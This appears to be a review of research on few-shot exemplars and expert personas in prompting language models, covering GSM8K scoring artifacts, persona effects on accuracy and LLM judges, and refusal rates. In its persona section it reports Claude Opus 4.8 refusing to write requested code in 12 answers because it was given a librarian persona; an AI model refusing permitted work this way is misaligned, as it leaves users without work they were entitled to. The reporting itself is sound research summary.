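Pushkin and colleagues tested three open models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. Mistral tuned one of them, Mathstral, for mathematics. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are general-purpose models, though Qwen's developers report improvements in reasoning. All three are small and old by current standards, and none is a reasoning model like R1.

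Each model attempted the roughly 1,300 GSM8K test problems with zero to 16 examples, picked at random from the dataset's training problems. The reported scores are averages over ten random selections.

The experiment is most useful for its comparison of two ways to extract answers from the same model outputs. Solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs and a number, such as "#### 15". One scoring method searched the model's output for that pattern and marked the answer wrong if the pattern was missing. The other asked the model, after it had finished, to return only its final answer as a single number.

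With one exemplar, Qwen scored 3.0% by the first method and 86.9% by the second. A simple formula accounts for the gap:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of answers that are readable} \times \text{share of those that are correct}$$

With one example, the program could not read 96.5% of Qwen's answers under the pattern rule. Qwen scored 3.0% overall, so it was right on about 86% of the 3.5% of answers that the program could read (3.0 / 3.5). The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other rows.

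| Exemplars | Score by follow-up question | Score by pattern | Unreadable under the pattern rule | Correct among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 14.7% | 82.4% | 84% |
| 4 | 87.6% | 52.8% | 39.9% | 88% |
| 8 | 86.4% | 72.9% | 16.1% | 87% |
| 16 | 84.5% | 81.1% | 4.6% | 85% |

Qwen's mathematics did not improve with exemplars, although its pattern score rose from 3% to 81%. The score rose because the model learned, after many exemplars, to write the four hash signs that the pattern required. A tester who saw only the pattern scores would mistake this for better mathematics.

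Asking for the format explicitly also solved the readability problem. With one exemplar plus an instruction on how to write the answer, fewer than 1% of Qwen's answers were unreadable, but its score, as measured by the follow-up question, was 83.4% instead of 86.9%.

Mathstral's loss, by contrast, is a real loss in accuracy. It scored 83.8% when given only the problem, and never more than 74.2% with exemplars from the dataset, whatever the extraction method. At its best setting with exemplars, which used eight, only 0.6% of its answers were unreadable, so unreadable answers account for less than one point of the nearly ten-point gap. The standard error with this many problems is also only about one point.

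The evidence that exemplars lowered Qwen's score is weaker than the paper claims. The text gives Qwen's best score with dataset exemplars as 83.4%, five points below its 88.6% with none. But the paper's table includes a score of 87.6%, with four exemplars and the follow-up question, and that one-point difference is about the size of the standard error. Qwen did lose more with other prompts, up to seven points with the format instruction and 16 exemplars.

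Llama scored 67.3% with only the problem and up to 80.3% with exemplars from the dataset. Adding "Let's think step by step" with no exemplars raised its score to 81.4%. The same sentence added only about two points for Mathstral and Qwen, compared with 30 points for text-davinci-002 in 2022.

These results mean that a few-shot baseline can make a new prompting method look more effective than it is. Developers often report mathematics scores with exemplars, and Mistral reported 77.1% for Mathstral on GSM8K, a score Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce. Suppose a new prompting method brings Mathstral to 84%. It would appear to add about ten points to the 74.2% few-shot baseline, but giving the model the problem alone would have done just as well.

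### Why exemplars can lower a score

When adding examples lowers a model's score, the cause could be answers that the scoring program can't read, style copied from the examples, or distraction. The first is the easiest to check, because a tester can count the answers that the program failed to read.

Adding exemplars can make scoring errors larger or smaller. In Pushkin's experiment, more exemplars made the answers easier to read. Dwivedi and Soni found nearly the opposite for Llama 3.3 70B in their news-sorting test. Their first scoring program failed to find a topic in 19.5% of the model's answers with no exemplars and in 76% with five, which gave a macro F1 score of 0.26 with five. A corrected program raised the five-exemplar score to 0.79, which was still 0.12 below the corrected score of 0.91 with no exemplars.

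Their explanation for the failures is doubtful, though. They write that Llama had buried its answer in long sentences, and give an example that ends with the topic "World". But the first program, as the paper prints it, would have found that word. The example is also longer than the 20 tokens the experiment allowed. The two programs did produce very different scores, but it is not clear why.

The best explanation for Mathstral's drop in score is that it copied the style of the dataset's exemplars. Pushkin and colleagues had each model solve the training problems itself, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and used those as exemplars in place of the dataset's. Mathstral scored 83.6% with 16 of its own solutions, almost the same as with no exemplars, but at most 73.5% with 16 from the dataset. The problems came from the same source in both cases, so the drop was apparently caused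 by the way people had written the dataset's solutions.

If models copy the style of their exemplars, a model that solves problems in a poor style should do worse with its own solutions as exemplars than with solutions from another source. Llama did score lower with its own solutions (between 72.8% and 77.7%) than with the dataset's (around 79%).

When a model commits to an answer before doing the calculation, the calculation comes too late to help. Llama tends to do this, as one of the paper's examples shows. A person has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water. Llama began with "16 liters", worked its way to 15, then subtracted the spilled litre a second time and returned to 16. Mathstral worked through the steps first and gave the answer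 last.

Pushkin and colleagues got better exemplars from Llama by prompting it with "Let's think step by step" when it wrote the solutions. Sixteen of these exemplars raised Llama's score to 84.4%, its best result in the experiment. Cheng and colleagues also saw signs of copying. They suggest that Ministral-8B, another small model, did worse because it picked up the simplified reasoning in its exemplars.

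The third explanation is that exemplars distract a model from its own way of reasoning. Pushkin and colleagues favour a broad version of this. They think exemplars guide a model but also give it a style to copy, a format to follow and extra context to process, and that these demands remain even as models improve and the guidance loses its value.

Extra text seems to distract these models little when it is in their own style. Mathstral scored at most about one point lower with exemplars it had written after "Let's think step by step" than with that sentence alone, and Qwen gained slightly. Cheng and colleagues' explanation, at least for the Qwen family, is that the models mostly ignored what the exemplars contained, which would explain why garbling half the words did so little harm.

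None of this has been shown for R1 or o1-preview. To find out whether style explains their losses, a tester would have to give them one set of exemplars with their own solutions and another with human solutions, and count the unreadable answers in each case. In the shootout, the three solved matches might have led R1 to count less carefully, or their format might have changed the way it wrote its answer. Albright and colleagues are not sure of the cause, but suggest that the models were unfamiliar with the question-and-answer layout.

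### Where exemplars still help

Examples still help some models that are weak at the task. Cheng and colleagues found clear gains in mathematics for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and for older ones such as LLaMA-2-7B. Size alone did not determine which models benefited, since Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is smaller than LLaMA-2-7B but newer, did best with no examples.

Strong models can also gain from examples when the task is to apply labels. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) gave four exemplars to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and to Qwen3-8B, a small model from the same year. The models had to sort news articles by topic, questions by the type of answer they call for, and film reviews into positive and negative. They also had to recognise irony and sarcasm in tweets. Each model did every task once answering directly and once reasoning step by step first.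 The table gives macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, without and with the exemplars.

| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 87.9 → 88.5 | 86.7 → 88.1 | 78.3 → 86.0 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| Question types | 92.6 → 93.4 | 92.3 → 93.4 | 81.8 → 78.3 | 76.0 → 85.9 |
| Film reviews | 95.3 → 96.0 | 95.3 → 96.2 | 92.9 → 93.8 | 90.6 → 92.8 |
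| Irony | 85.9 → 86.7 | 86.0 → 89.2 | 44.0 → 60.7 | 66.1 → 78.2 |
| Sarcasm | 75.0 → 76.0 | 75.3 → 78.2 | 32.0 → 42.3 | 53.0 → 63.1 |

GPT-5.2 improved in all ten comparisons, by between 0.7 and 3.2 points. Several of these gains are too small to mean much individually. The question-type test, for example, has 500 items, so its standard error is about one point. But if exemplars made no difference, some of the ten changes should have been negative.

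Qwen3-8B changed much more, from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 16.6. Its results show that examples and written-out reasoning can partly replace each other. On news topics, four examples with a direct answer (86.0) beat step-by-step reasoning without examples (83.9). On irony, reasoning alone did better than examples alone, and the two together did best.

The largest gains came on irony and sarcasm, where the right answer depends partly on where the people who labelled the tweets drew the line. Exemplars can show a model where that line is, which it cannot work out by reasoning. Qwen's score without exemplars supports this explanation. It answered only 32% of the yes-or-no sarcasm questions correctly, whereas guessing would get about 50%, so it was probably applying a consistent standard that differed from the labellers'. Four exemplars raised its score only to 44%.

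GSM8K problems have no such convention to learn. The correct number follows from the question, so for a model that can already do the mathematics, exemplars add little except a style and a format. This would explain how GPT-5.2 could benefit from exemplars while o1-preview and R1 did worse with them. The comparison is not clean, however, because Guo's experiment limited ordinary answers to 512 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often write on hard problems. It may therefore be weak evidence of how exemplars affect long reasoning.

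Examples help less reliably when the hard part is seeing what is in an image. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images that materials scientists use, such as electron microscope pictures of metal surfaces. They tested models that accept images and text, including GPT-4o. Examples helped some models, but others became erratic or got worse, and the models still performed far below human experts.

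### How many exemplars to use

The best number of examples varies by model, even on a single task. When Dwivedi and Soni had models sort news, GPT-4o-mini did best with eight examples, Gemini Flash Lite and Llama 3.1 8B with two, and two other Llama models with none.

Llama 3.1 8B's macro F1 rose from 0.53 without exemplars to 0.86 with one, then fell to 0.55 with eight. The rise looks like a format effect, since one exemplar can hardly teach a model four news topics. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the longer prompt with eight exemplars overwhelmed the model, but they did not test this.

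This model gained a lot from one exemplar but almost nothing from eight, so testing only one of those counts would have given a misleading picture of how much exemplars help.

The experiment used only 200 articles from one dataset, and the gains of the two steadier models, GPT-4o-mini (from 0.84 to 0.90) and Gemini (a smaller rise), were not statistically significant. The study estimated that detecting differences that small reliably would take about 700 articles. Chance in the choice of test articles is very unlikely to explain the Llama models' large swings. But changing the number of exemplars also changed which ones were in the prompt, so a dip at two exemplars may reflect those two articles more than the number two.

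Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, the newest flagship model in these comparisons, only with four exemplars and with none, so their results cannot show whether its score would peak and fall in the same way. The evidence of harm comes from older systems, and none of these studies directly tested whether a current reasoning model would, like Mathstral, lose accuracy in mathematics when given human-written exemplars.

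## Expert personas and correct answers

Unlike an example, the sentence "You are an expert chemist" gives a model no method or format to copy. Still, Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports that guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to assign roles. Testers can check whether this advice works on questions with known right answers.

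### The argument for a persona

The argument has three premises:

1. A model's training text includes writing by experts and by lay people on the same subjects.
2. An expert role makes the model's output more like the expert writing.
3. Expert writing is more often right.

If all three hold, the role should raise accuracy. This argument resembles the Bayesian account of exemplars, but the evidence is the role rather than the exemplars.

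Some invented numbers show how much depends on the second premise. Suppose a model gets 90% of chemistry questions right when it writes like a chemist and 60% when it writes like a lay person. If $w$ is the share of its answers written like a chemist's, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9w + 0.6(1 - w)$$

A model that splits its answers evenly gets 75%, and a persona that raises $w$ from 0.5 to 0.9 brings it to 87%. But companies train chat models to give everyone good answers, so $w$ may already be 0.95 with a plain prompt. Such a model would get 88.5%, and no persona could take it above 90%, because a role adds no facts. In that case the second premise fails, because a persona can hardly make the output more expert.

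A role can still make such a model less accurate. If "You are a beginner in chemistry" lowers $w$ to 0.2, accuracy falls to 66%. So if a model already answers about as well as it can, the right role should barely change its accuracy, but a wrong one could lower it substantially.

The third premise is doubtful too, because plenty of text that sounds expert is wrong.

### The early gains

Several experiments in 2023 seemed to support personas, but their prompts or comparisons often included more than a bare role.

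Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) tested expert personas on Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. The model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects. The prompt asked which answer it would choose "if you were" a given kind of expert. The researchers took whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability as the next token, so the model could not reason first. Of these experts, it did best as one in the exact subject, worse as one in a related subject, and worst as one in an unrelated field.

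However, every prompt in this experiment contained a role. The neutral roles were "student", "average student", "person" and "average person", and the first two could lower scores. The results show that roles can change accuracy, but not that an expert role gives higher accuracy than no role.

*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used much longer personas. For each request, GPT-3.5 first wrote a description of a suitable expert and then answered with that description in the prompt. For a request to describe the structure of an atom, the description mentioned protons, neutrons, electrons, a central nucleus and electron shells, so the prompt already contained much of a good answer.

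GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of answers and preferred the expert version in 48.5% and the plain version in 23%. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words to the plain answers' 108. Xu and colleagues did not check either set against an answer key. When *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the method on reasoning benchmarks, accuracy rose by only 1% on average. If the method had no effect, a difference at least that large would still turn up about one time in five.

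*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported the largest gains in correct answers. It tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 12 reasoning benchmarks, and its role-play prompt produced more correct answers than the plain question on ten of them. When the task was to join the last letters of several names, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 84.2%.

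This prompt was a short conversation. In the first message, the model was told it was an excellent teacher showing students how to join the last letters of words, which also restated the task. In the second, the model accepted the role. Kong and colleagues sampled several of these replies, picked the one that best captured the role, and used it for every question.

In the example Kong and colleagues print, the model answered immediately and wrongly when given the plain prompt, but went through the names one by one when given the role. "Let's think step by step" had a similar but smaller effect on this task (53.2%). It did better than the role on two other tasks where the model did not reason unprompted, scoring 98.8% against 89.4% for following coin flips and 73.5% against 67.7% for tracking objects that people swap. Kong and colleagues concluded that role-play can trigger a chain of thought.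 Reasoning models don't need that trigger, so these gains are weak evidence of how a role would affect them.

The model already wrote out its steps on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and "Let's think step by step" barely helped there. The role prompt still raised the score by ten points. Kong and colleagues built up the prompt in stages, which shows where the gain came from:

| Prompt | AQuA score |
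|---|---|
| The question alone | 53.5% |
| "You are a math teacher" | 57.1% |
| An excellent teacher who always teaches correctly, with the user as a student | 60.2% |
| The same, with a reply accepting the role | 61.4% |
| The same, with a longer and more enthusiastic reply | 63.8% |

The bare role accounts for 3.6 of the 10.3 points. AQuA's test set has only 254 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the 3.6-point gain could be due to chance.

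Kong and colleagues also changed the role while keeping the conversational form. A mathematician scored 60.2%, and a farmer and a police officer each scored 59.8%. Most of the mathematician's gain over the plain question therefore did not come from mathematical expertise. The maths teacher scored 4 points higher than the farmer, but a "math rookie" scored 45.3%, 14.5 points below the farmer.

The early figures still appear in recent work. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a study of personas in programming, cites accuracy gains of 10 to 60% from role-playing, which match Kong's results on AQuA and the last-letter task.

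### 162 roles on factual questions

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared bare roles with no role. It tested nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. Of the 162 roles, 112 were occupations, such as lawyer or software engineer, and 50 were relationships, such as mother or friend. Some prompts gave the model the role ("You are a lawyer") and others gave it to the user ("You are talking to a lawyer").

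No role did significantly better than the question alone. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered the scores of particular models. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion weights, were insensitive to all 162 roles. Prompts that assigned the role to the user did slightly better than those that assigned it to the model.

Accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher when the role matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, than when it did not. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to one extra correct answer in 250 questions.

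The first version of the paper was more favourable to roles. Learn Prompting's online guide *Role Prompting* quotes its claim that interpersonal roles consistently improve performance, but expresses doubt that the differences were significant. The final version, from 2024, no longer supports the quoted claim.

Results were similar when Wharton's Generative AI Labs tested six models on harder, graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Knowledge at Wharton reports that expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

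The main contrary result comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), which reports better scores across tasks and model sizes. Its prompt combined a role with a request for step-by-step reasoning, so a comparison with the bare question cannot isolate the effect of the role. But accuracy also fell when the experimenters changed "expert" to "amateur" or left the word out. Since the drop with "amateur" could be explained by bad roles doing harm, the drop without "expert" is better evidence that the word itself can help, at least in a prompt of this kind.

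### Choosing the role in advance

Even if no role helps on average, different roles might help on different questions. Zheng and colleagues found that picking the best of the 162 roles for each question raised accuracy a great deal. But this required knowing which answers were right, and with so many attempts at each question, some will be right by chance.

A useful method has to choose the role before the result is known. One of Zheng's methods picked the role whose prompt was most similar in meaning to the question. Another used a small language model to identify the question's subject, then picked the role that had done best on separate training questions about that subject. A third trained the small model to predict good roles directly.

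Most of these methods barely beat choosing a role at random, and with Qwen they did worse. The subject classifier was right 78.1% of the time, against 5.2% for guessing, so failure to recognise the subject was not the main problem. Knowing the subject did not show which role would work.

Zheng and colleagues tried to explain why accuracy differed between roles by measuring how common each role's name is, how similar the prompt is to the question, and how predictable the prompt is to the model. All three measures correlated weakly with accuracy, and the direction of the correlation sometimes changed from one model to another. They concluded that the effect of a role on a given question may be largely random.

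In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas, and 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as a control for the effect of rewording. Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases for every model and dataset. The content of a persona therefore affects the output, but this doesn't mean that anyone can predict which persona will produce more correct answers.

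Letting the model choose its own role may work better. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports that this often helped on common-sense and reading questions, again in combination with step-by-step reasoning. Confirming the benefit would require comparing the model's chosen role with a random one, as Zheng did, and using the same request to reason in both prompts.

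### Names, colours and levels of education

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) set three requirements for personas before measuring their effects. A model given an expert persona should score at least as well as it does without one. Persona details that are irrelevant to the task, such as a name, should not change the score. Relevant details, such as education, should change it in the expected direction.

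The first two requirements use the same quantity. If $M(p)$ is the score with persona $p$ and $M(\varnothing)$ the score without one, then

$$\text{advantage}(p) = M(p) - M(\varnothing)$$

Expert personas should have an advantage of zero or more. The measure for irrelevant personas is the lowest advantage among them, which should be zero.

The third requirement uses Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of persona pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose an expert in an unrelated field scores 70%, one in a related field 74%, and one in the right field 73%. Two pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so the correlation is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

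Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on 27 tasks. The tasks contained 21,575 questions on facts, logic and mathematics. Some expert personas, such as "expert in biology", were fixed for a whole task. Others, such as "expert in Minoan civilization", were specific to one question, and another language model wrote these after reading the question.

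Expert personas improved the score or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B with moderately specialised experts did best, improving significantly on 37% of tasks and getting significantly worse on none. Gemma-2 27B with very specialised experts got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Expert personas tended to help or make no difference in history, and to hurt or make no difference in physics and engineering.

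With all models and tasks pooled, fixed expert personas brought no significant gain, but the more specialised question-specific ones did. These may have helped by containing a hint. For example, "Expert in properties of the ceiling function" identifies the mathematics in the question. Larger models gained more from these personas than small ones did. If hints were the whole explanation, small models should probably have gained most, since they have more trouble working out what a question needs. Perhaps larger models were better at using the hint, or the role had some effect of its own.

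Each irrelevant persona contained only a name, such as "Your name is Gustavo", or a favourite colour. These personas changed scores significantly, usually for the worse, in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

This measure is pessimistic because it takes the worst of twelve names or six colours. The lowest of twelve scores will usually be somewhat below the baseline even if names cause only random changes. But the smallest task had 200 questions, which makes the standard error at most about 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain a drop of almost 30 points. Irrelevant details also caused significant losses in the pooled analysis, which did not select the worst case.

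Part of such a drop could come from answer extraction. The experiment used fixed text patterns to find the answers, and the patterns might miss some if a model answering as Gustavo writes them differently. Asking afterwards for the answer alone, as in Pushkin's mathematics experiment, would help to separate missed answers from a real loss of accuracy.

Relevant details had the expected effect on average, but it was small. Each step up in education added 0.7 points, and each step towards a more specialised expert added 0.8. Moving from an unrelated field to a related one added 0.2 points, as did moving from a related field to the right one. Together, the two moves make 0.4 points, the same as Zheng's figure for a matching role. The largest effects in this experiment therefore came from irrelevant details.

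Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes, or by having them answer without a persona and then revise the answer with one. These changes made the two largest models more robust without removing the benefit of expert personas. Overall, however, they weakened that benefit and did not improve robustness, because the smaller models did worse.

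### Personas that make a model decline the task

Personas based on social groups can also lower scores. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested four models with 19 personas on 24 datasets and found widespread bias in reasoning, with scores falling severely for some groups' personas. Sometimes the model declined to answer in its assigned role. In other cases it answered normally but was wrong more often, which only a comparison of scores could reveal. Simple instructions were not enough to prevent the bias.

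In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) found a similar kind of refusal in a much stronger model. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks. The personas were several-paragraph biographies of a thorough engineer named Maya, a minimalist engineer named Ron and a research librarian named Linnea. Each model did every task five times with each persona and five times with none, producing 480 outputs. The scores are the average share of automated tests the code passed.

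| Persona | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Maya, thorough engineer | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Ron, minimalist engineer | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Linnea, research librarian | 0.67 | 0.95 |

No persona raised either model's score. Ron's biography shortened Opus's output by 30%, possibly because it mentioned that his own code tends to be short. Maya's biography made the output 16% longer but no more correct.

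Linnea's biography said nothing about code, and Salomon and colleagues had included it only as a control. Opus nevertheless said in 55 of 60 answers, usually at the start, that it was a librarian and not a software developer, and 12 answers contained no code. GPT-5.5 never gave such a disclaimer or left out the code.

Those 12 refusals to write code account for almost three quarters of the drop, assuming they all scored zero. The other 48 answers must then have averaged 0.84 to give an overall score of 0.67. If the 12 had instead scored 0.92, as Opus did without a persona, the overall average would have been about 0.86. Opus could do these tasks, so the persona lowered its performance but didn't reveal a lack of capability.

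Salomon and colleagues fixed their main hypotheses before collecting data but noticed and counted the disclaimers afterwards, so the disclaimer finding needs to be replicated. The lack of gains is also weak evidence, because both models already passed nearly all the tests. A better test of expert personas would use problems that a current reasoning model solves about half the time. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* also raises the question of whether roles still help models that reason without being asked.

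Personas can also affect more than accuracy. PRISM, a 2026 study summarised in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), found that expert personas helped models on tasks that depend on alignment (training to behave as people want) but made them worse at recalling knowledge.

Developers can give a coding agent a skill instead of a persona. A skill is a file of instructions that the agent loads when a task requires it, and it can contain procedures that a job title does not. But *mimeo* (2026), a paper on building such files from experts' published work, reports that SWE-Skills-Bench tested 49 public skills on about 565 software tasks and found almost no effect.

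## Expert personas and the style, safety and judged quality of answers

Expert personas showed little benefit in tests with an answer key, but many requests have no single right answer. A patient who asks about chest pain needs advice that is clear and suitably cautious as well as correct. A persona might improve clarity and caution, or it might only make the answer sound like an expert's, and graders don't always distinguish the two.

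### How graders score open-ended answers

To score answers without an answer key, a tester writes a list of criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and safety. A grader then rates each answer on each criterion, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, or picks the better of two answers. Human graders are slow and expensive, so the grader is often another language model, called an LLM judge.

A grader who doesn't know the subject may judge an answer by signs of expertise, such as technical terms, references, length and a confident tone. A persona can add these signs without adding knowledge. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 to estimate how many of ten questions they could answer. The models gave higher estimates as an "expert" than as a "layman", although their accuracy stayed about the same.

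In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants, most of whom were not experts in the subjects, tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

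LLM judges also respond to claims of expertise. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of answers, each labelled with a claimed author. Moving the label "Expert" from one answer to the other shifted its verdicts by 18%, while moving the label "Human" shifted them by 7%. The judges' explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and did not reveal the label's effect.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several signs of expertise separately on newer models. The researchers made the wrong answers look better and left the correct ones plain or made them hesitant. The table shows how often each model, acting as judge, still chose the correct answer, out of 500 pairs per test.

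| Advantage given to the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations and scholarly jargon | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Confident wording, against a hesitant correct answer | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |

The first two tests drew on the same set of factual questions. The judges did well on the second, so they probably knew most of the answers and the fake citations misled them on the first. Warning Claude about citations raised its score from 78.8% to 90.6%. Confident wording did little harm here, but a judge has less to check it against when the question asks for advice. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human graders as well as models.

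Giving a judge the means to check the work doesn't always help. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. It still marked the run as a failure after reading a false assessment that it took to be an expert's.

### More depth, less clarity

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. They wrote prompts for 38 expert roles, from cardiologist to software architect, and compared four conditions:

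1. The model gets no role.
2. The model gets a general role, such as "You are an expert economist".
3. A search program picks the role prompt closest in meaning to the question.
4. The search program makes a shortlist, and another language model picks the role from it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria without knowing which condition had produced them.

| Criterion | No role | General role | Role from search | Role from search and model |
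|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.92 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.78 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Correctness on time-sensitive matters | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Average, as reported | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.38 |

Roles made the answers deeper and less clear, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Which prompt wins therefore depends on how much the tester values each quality. Suppose only depth and clarity count, with weight $w$ on depth and $1-w$ on clarity. Going from no role to the fourth condition changes the score by

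$$0.285w - 0.346(1-w)$$

This is positive only if depth gets more than about 55% of the weight.

The results also varied with the kind of question. On 850 advisory questions, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, the fourth condition averaged 4.403 and the plain prompt 4.376. On 284 conceptual questions, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the fourth condition averaged 4.319 and the plain prompt 4.435, a gap about four times as large.

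The fourth condition did best in medicine (4.457 against 4.394 for the plain prompt) and psychology (4.445 against 4.389), while the plain prompt did best in the other four subjects. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people asking about their health value caution and structure, whereas questions in the other subjects more often called for a short explanation in plain language.

Depth scores rose but accuracy and clarity scores did not, so scoring the criteria separately seems to have limited any bias the judge had toward expert-sounding prose. The depth score is harder to interpret because the 38 role prompts deliberately encouraged professional terminology and produced longer answers. The judge may have rewarded vocabulary and length as well as content. The experiment also used only one answering model, one judge and questions written for the test.

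### Gains and losses by task

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), which introduced PRISM, tested personas on open-ended and multiple-choice questions using six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each persona came in three lengths, from a bare label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens.

The open-ended questions came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. With long personas, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher in writing, roleplay, reasoning (+0.40), science and technology (+0.60), and extracting information from text (+0.65). It scored lower in coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10).

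In two of the paper's examples, one answer scored higher with a persona and the other scored lower. When asked for an email requesting feedback on a financial report, Qwen with a writing persona added a subject line and a list of specific points, and its score rose from 7 to 9. When asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, Mistral-7B gave the correct 35/36 without a persona and scored 9, but with the mathematician persona it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5.

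Each category has only ten questions, so a fall of 7.5 points on one question lowers the category average by 0.75, more than any of the changes listed for Qwen. The paper's main table also has different figures for some categories, including a gain of only 0.20 for extraction and a loss of 0.85 for humanities. Qwen's average over all eight categories barely changed.

The next table compares each model's results without a persona and with a persona that Hu and colleagues matched to the task. The last two are small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

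| Model | MT-Bench average | MMLU accuracy | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 → 7.53 | 71.7% → 69.0% | 60.3% → 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 → 7.16 | 59.8% → 58.4% | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.23 → 7.46 | 68.4% → 46.3% | 52.9% → 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.51 → 6.73 | 53.1% → 50.5% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.78 → 6.73 | 52.6% → 34.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

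Longer personas produced larger gains and larger losses. In a separate comparison of persona lengths on MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest.

Hu and colleagues also compared putting the persona in the user's message with putting it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first. The position mattered for Llama, which they describe as the model most strongly trained to follow system prompts, but hardly mattered for Qwen or Mixtral.

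In the R1-trained models, every persona, whatever its field, tended to raise MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and science. Hu and colleagues think the extra text, not the expertise, prompted more of the reasoning these models had learned from R1.

### Refusals of harmful requests

A persona called "Safety Monitor" produced the largest gain in refusals. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the long version of the persona raised the refusal rate by 17.7 points, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The bare label "You are a safety monitor" raised it by 8.9 points.

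The test used only 79 prompts. Refusals rose from 42 to 56, and each rate has a standard error of 5 to 6 points. On HarmBench, which has 400 harmful prompts, Qwen's refusals rose from 62.0% to 66.8%. Mistral refused 68.4% of the JailbreakBench prompts with or without the matched persona.

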